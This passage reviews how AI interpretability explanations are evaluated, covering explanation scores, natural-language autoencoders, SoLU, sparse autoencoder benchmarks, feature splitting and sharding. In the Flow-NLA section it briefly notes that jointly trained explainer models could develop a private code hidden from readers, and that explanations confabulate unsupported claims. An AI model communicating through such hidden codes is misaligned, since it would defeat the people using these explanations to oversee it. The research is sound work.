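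In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a grader that took no part in training. They gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a description and a question about the original text, but not the text itself. They then repeated the question with the description of a closely related text for which the answer is different. For example, the answer to "Who lent the book?" is Alice for "Alice lent Bob a book" and Bob for "Bob lent Alice a book".

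If $y$ is the correct answer, the measure is

$$\log\frac{p(y \mid z_{\text{matched}})}{p(y \mid z_{\text{mismatched}})}$$

A description that mentions only that someone lent a book scores 0, because it fits both texts. Across three open models, the average score rose from 0.6–1.1 before joint training to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred updates. An average of 1.2 means the matched description makes the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable as the mismatched one does (on a geometric average), and 2.4 means about 11 times. DeepSeek could not have learned a private code from the training, so the descriptions must have become more informative to an ordinary reader.

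The explanations also became less reliable. Another DeepSeek judge compared each claim with the source text and counted those that the text contradicted or did not support. These claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved. In four autoencoders that Anthropic had released, contradicted or unsupported claims made up 76% to 93% of the total. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a substantial but roughly constant rate of false claims during training. The two studies used different models and judges, and Lek and colleagues also counted unsupported claims. A correct description of what the model expects to come next could count as unsupported because it is not in the source text.

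### What squared error cannot reward

Lek and colleagues also proved that the usual reward can ignore useful information. Let $H$ be a random vector among those that could have led to a given description, and let $\mu$ be the average of these vectors. Both $H$ and the reconstruction $u$ have length 1, so the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert H-u\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,\mu\cdot u$$

The best reconstruction points in the direction of $\mu$, the average of the possible vectors, and leaves an error of $2-2\lVert\mu\rVert$. Any detail that narrows down the possible vectors without changing their average therefore doesn't increase the reward, even with a perfect reconstructor.

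Suppose the vector is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The average is zero, so the lowest possible error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but right and left also average to zero, so the error is still 2. The verbaliser gets a higher reward for specifying "right", but no extra reward for "horizontal". Real activations are unlikely to cancel out so exactly, so the example does not show how much this problem matters in practice.

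The proposed alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the vector and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the reconstructor can infer from the description "horizontal" that the original vector points right. In the four-direction example, this description earns about $\log 2$, or 0.69, more than an uninformative one.

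The researchers compared the two rewards on the same three models:

| Subject model | Reward | Classification accuracy | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Squared error | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Squared error | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
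| Apertus 8B | Squared error | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| Apertus 8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and produced fewer unsupported claims, but these still made up well over half of the total. The proof explains why some true details go unrewarded, but it doesn't explain why false ones appear. Neither reward compares the description with the source text, so a false detail isn't penalised if it leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Flow-NLA also trains its verbaliser and reconstructor together, so they could still develop a private code.

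## Choosing parts of a model by their scores

Researchers can also raise a score by changing which part of the model they explain. If GPT-4 explains a unit as "days of the week" but the unit also activates on recipes, they can rewrite the explanation or look for another unit that activates only on days of the week. The new unit may deserve its high score, but a set of units chosen because they are easy to explain may reveal little about how the model works.

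### Searching for directions

Many neurons have no good short explanation, so Bills and colleagues searched for directions that do. Leo Gao had the idea and ran the experiments. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the search starts from a random direction and repeats two steps:

1. GPT-4 explains the direction and simulates its activations from the explanation.
2. The researchers hold the simulated activations fixed and adjust the direction so that its true activations correlate better with them.

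Let $\mathbf{x}_i$ be the layer's activations on token $i$, $\mathbf{v}$ the direction and $p_i$ the simulated activation. The direction's true activation is $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i$, and the second step uses gradient ascent to increase

$$r(\mathbf{v}) = \text{corr}\big(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i,\; p_i\big)$$

Gradient ascent moves $\mathbf{v}$ in small steps, each in the direction that raises $r$ fastest. This works because $p_i$ stays the same while $\mathbf{v}$ moves. Suppose a direction activates strongly on days of the week and weakly on recipes, and GPT-4's explanation mentions only the days. The ascent then reduces the weight of neurons that respond to recipes, so the same explanation becomes more accurate.

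In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. About 1.5% of neurons scored higher than 0.718.

The gain shows that the layer contains directions that are much easier to explain than its typical neuron, as expected if the model stores concepts in superposition. But these directions may not be the units the model itself uses. With the simulator's predictions fixed, the best direction is the one that linear regression would find when fitting those predictions from the layer's activations. The second step therefore builds a probe for whatever the explanation describes. It can succeed for any concept that the activations encode linearly, even one that later layers don't use.

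Regression can also fit noise. A direction in a layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 adjustable weights, while ten 64-token texts contain 640 tokens, so some direction will normally match any set of predictions perfectly, including those from a nonsensical explanation. Even with 64,000 tokens, the best fit to noise would have a correlation of about 0.32. A direction's score is therefore informative only on texts that were not used to find it.

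Finding out whether the model uses a direction requires an intervention, such as swapping activations. When Huang and colleagues did this, even neurons with high-scoring explanations had little or no effect.

The score also doesn't measure coverage. Searches from different starting points may keep finding the same easy concepts, and the average score would stay high. To measure coverage, researchers could subtract everything the directions account for and check how much of the variation in the layer's activations remains.

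### Changing the neurons themselves

OpenAI also raised explanation scores by training models with different activation functions (the last step in each neuron's calculation). Jeff Wu ran these experiments, and Gabriel Goh suggested a sparse activation function, which leaves fewer neurons active at once.

A year earlier, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, had tried something similar at Anthropic, with people judging the neurons. Their function multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax, a share of the total that strongly favours the largest values:

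$$\text{SoLU}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} * \text{softmax}(\mathbf{x})$$

Layer values of (4, 0, 0, 0) stay almost the same, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. This makes the model more likely to give a concept its own neuron instead of spreading it over several. In blinded tests, people could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of neurons, up from 35%, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

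On its own, the function made models perform as if they were 30% to 50% smaller. An extra normalisation step, which subtracts the layer's average and divides by its standard deviation, removed this loss in performance. But normalisation can undo the shrinking. The function reduces (1, 1, 0, 0) to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), and normalisation turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1). Later layers therefore receive the same pattern they would have received without the shrinking, while people who examine the neurons before normalisation see only small activations.

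Elhage and colleagues suspect that some superposition survives in this way and makes certain concepts even harder to find, though they still consider the new activation function a net improvement. A simulation score would tend to miss these concepts, because strong activations influence a correlation most. Higher scores after a change of activation function may therefore mean that the model has become easier to understand, or that the difficult concepts have moved into weak activations.

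### Comparing autoencoder designs

Karvonen and colleagues computed average explanation scores and seven other measures for more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. They note that explanation scores often don't distinguish between designs. This is consistent with *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, where design accounted for a small share of the variation in scores.

Other measures separated the designs more clearly. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and specific features together in nested groups, did best on five of the eight measures for Gemma 2 2B at the usual levels of sparsity, even though they reconstructed activations less accurately than some other designs. One of those five measures tests whether removing a few features removes an unwanted concept, and their advantage on it did not appear in the smaller Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think this may be because the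 smaller model represents the tested concepts too weakly.

The dictionary's width, meaning its number of features, also matters. As width grew from 4,096 to 65,536, explanation scores and reconstruction quality generally rose for every design. But feature absorption, which leaves gaps in general features, got worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Most designs also became worse at isolating a concept in a few features. A researcher who chose the width by explanation score would miss both problems.

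Part of the rise may occur because SAEBench's score has a higher floor for rare features. With 50 features active per token, a judge that always answered "None" would score roughly 55% at a width of 4,096 and 70% at 65,536.

Sparsity creates a similar conflict. Karvonen and colleagues found that fewer active features often improve explanation scores but worsen reconstruction. Across 246 of the SAEBench autoencoders, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found a rank correlation of −0.66 between the two measures, and −0.88 among the narrowest autoencoders. The autoencoder with the highest explanation score therefore tends to lose more of the model's information.

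### Splitting and coverage

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting causes much of the trouble with wide dictionaries. A narrow dictionary might have one feature for days of the week, while a wide one has a separate feature for each day. All seven explanations can be correct, and the finer detail may be useful, but someone who wants to remove the whole concept has to find all seven features.

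Splitting a feature can raise a dictionary's average score without explaining anything new. Suppose a dictionary has nine features that score 0.9 and one that scores 0.5, for an average of 0.86. If one of the nine splits into 11 features that each score 0.9, the average rises to 0.88. Deleting the feature that scores 0.5 instead would raise the original average to 0.90, but the dictionary would then explain less.

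Good reconstruction guards against the deletion but not the splitting. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with only one feature active at a time. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own feature, but nobody would learn anything from it.

There is also no single correct dictionary to compare against. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders that differed only in random seed shared just 30% of their features. Two such dictionaries could have the same average score but cover largely different concepts.

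### The features that contribute most

An average also gives a feature that is barely active the same weight as one that dominates the reconstruction. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, from October 2026, measures a feature's dominance on a token as its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

In a typical autoencoder in the study, the ten most frequently active features account for 7.8% of the activation on a token, even though the dictionary has thousands of features. In some autoencoders they account for more than 30%.

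The study covered more than 600 autoencoders. For each, the researchers ranked features by average dominance, divided them into quarters and sampled 20 from each quarter. The open model Mistral-7B wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, then used it to rank three texts by how strongly they activated the feature. One text had high activation, one medium and one low. The score is the share of rankings with all three texts in the right order, so guessing would give 17%.

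Features in the most dominant quarter scored 61.8% on average and the rest 64.1%. The difference varied by design:

| Design | Most dominant quarter | Difference from the other three, in points |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | −5.9 |
| TopK | 59.2% | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6% | −4.0 |
| P-anneal | 67.1% | −3.2 |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | +1.1 |
| Gated | 60.8% | +1.7 |

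The overall difference is statistically clear but small. With every feature weighted equally, the average is about 63.5%, less than two points above the figure for the dominant features. The pattern may also depend on the model. Among public autoencoders for three Qwen3 models, the dominant features scored lower in only 42% to 50% of cases, compared with 75% for Gemma 2 9B.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* interprets the lower scores as hidden polysemanticity. A feature with one meaning could also score low if its strength depends on something that a short explanation leaves out. Allowing explanations of up to 60 words instead of 15 did not reduce the gap in scores, which counts somewhat against this alternative. A test on artificial activations with 128 known concepts, which needed no language model, also supports the paper's interpretation. In 71 of 105 autoencoders, the dominant features were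 significantly less closely tied to a single concept than the others.

The researchers applied a standard yes-or-no test to the same features in two autoencoders to see whether it would reveal the problem. The dominant features scored 11.8 and 9.5 points lower than the rest on the ranking test, but 0.1 and 0.4 points higher on the yes-or-no test. The researchers had picked these two autoencoders because they showed a gap on the ranking test, so chance may have enlarged that gap. The gap also varied with the models used as explainer and grader, ranging from 3 to 19 points across four pairings in a check on six autoencoders.

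### Different explanations for the same effect

The study also measured redundancy, counting two features as near-duplicates if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median autoencoder, dominant features had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature.

Explanations don't always reveal this, because two features can have similar effects but activate on different tokens. In an autoencoder for Pythia-160M, one feature activates on "the" and another on possessives such as "its" and "whose". In a test collection, the first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only seven tokens in common. Their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either direction to the model's activations made "aim" more likely as the next word after phrases such as "The committee's primary".

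The study calls this feature sharding. A grader could give both explanations high scores, and a researcher reading them would have no reason to suspect that the features do similar things. It is unclear how common sharding is. About a fifth of feature pairs with similar directions activate in largely separate places, but so do most pairs with unrelated directions. GPT-5.6 Sol checked whether the similar pairs that activate separately had two related meanings. It consistently found such meanings in 16% of cases and lacked enough evidence in about half.

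### The case for using the score

Explanation scores are still useful, partly because they are cheap. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that explaining and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. The scores also work for any unit that has activations, whereas many other measures can test only a small share of a dictionary because they need labelled examples of a concept.

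Score comparisons are most convincing when the differences are large, such as those between features and random directions in the early layers of small Pythia models. A noisy score can establish a difference that large, even if it can't rank two similar autoencoders.

Other measures also have faults. In SAEBench, scores from probing for a concept with a few features barely differed between sparse autoencoder designs. The test for removing dangerous knowledge had only one usable question set, because Gemma 2 2B did too poorly on the others.

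Reconstruction measures can mislead too. A common one replaces activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much of the model's predictive ability survives. If $L$ is the model's prediction error with its original activations, with the reconstruction, or with zeros in their place, the recovered share is

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstructed}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

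A perfect copy scores 1. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, report 1.03 for a new design, meaning that the model predicted text better with the reconstruction than with its own activations. They attribute this to the autoencoder removing parts of the activation that don't help the prediction. But their method uses the actual next token to choose which layer to reconstruct, so the choice could carry information about that token. Either way, the reconstruction has changed the model's behaviour, so a score above 1 is not evidence of a more faithful copy.

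### Which measure catches which failure

Since the measures have different faults, researchers can use one to check another:

| Possible failure | Measure that can reveal it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary omits information | Reconstruction error or recovered share | Splitting can go unnoticed |
| A general feature has gaps | Absorption test | SAEBench tests only features for first letters |
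| Features have overlapping effects | Similarity of their directions | Similar directions may still serve different purposes |
| One concept is spread over many features | Probing with one feature, or removing a few | Requires labelled concepts |
| The model does not use a feature as its explanation suggests | Interventions on the model | Results cover only the behaviour tested |
| The features do not help with real work | Downstream tasks, such as removing knowledge or auditing | Success may not carry over to other tasks |

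Removing features can test what information they contain or whether the language model uses them. In SAEBench's spurious correlation test, researchers start with a classifier that has learned to use gender when predicting a person's profession. They set the features most closely tied to gender to zero and check whether the classifier gets better at identifying professions. This shows whether a few features contain the gender information, but not whether the language model uses them, because the classifier reads the activations directly.

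RAVEL, another of the eight measures, tests how changing feature values affects the model's output. Researchers transfer selected feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and let the model continue the text. Ideally, it now places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French. An explanation score does not directly measure whether a feature for countries also carries information about languages.

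Even RAVEL scores are hard to interpret without a second measure. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports a rank correlation of 0.97 between RAVEL scores and recovered share. The two are related because an autoencoder can't transfer information it hasn't captured. A low RAVEL score may therefore mean that the country is missing from the reconstruction, rather than entangled with the language.

Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the measures into one number, because the weights would be arbitrary and the total could hide important trade-offs. They recommend training each new design at several levels of sparsity and comparing it with existing designs across the whole range. A design that scores best at only one level may do so because of noise or because it has fewer active features.
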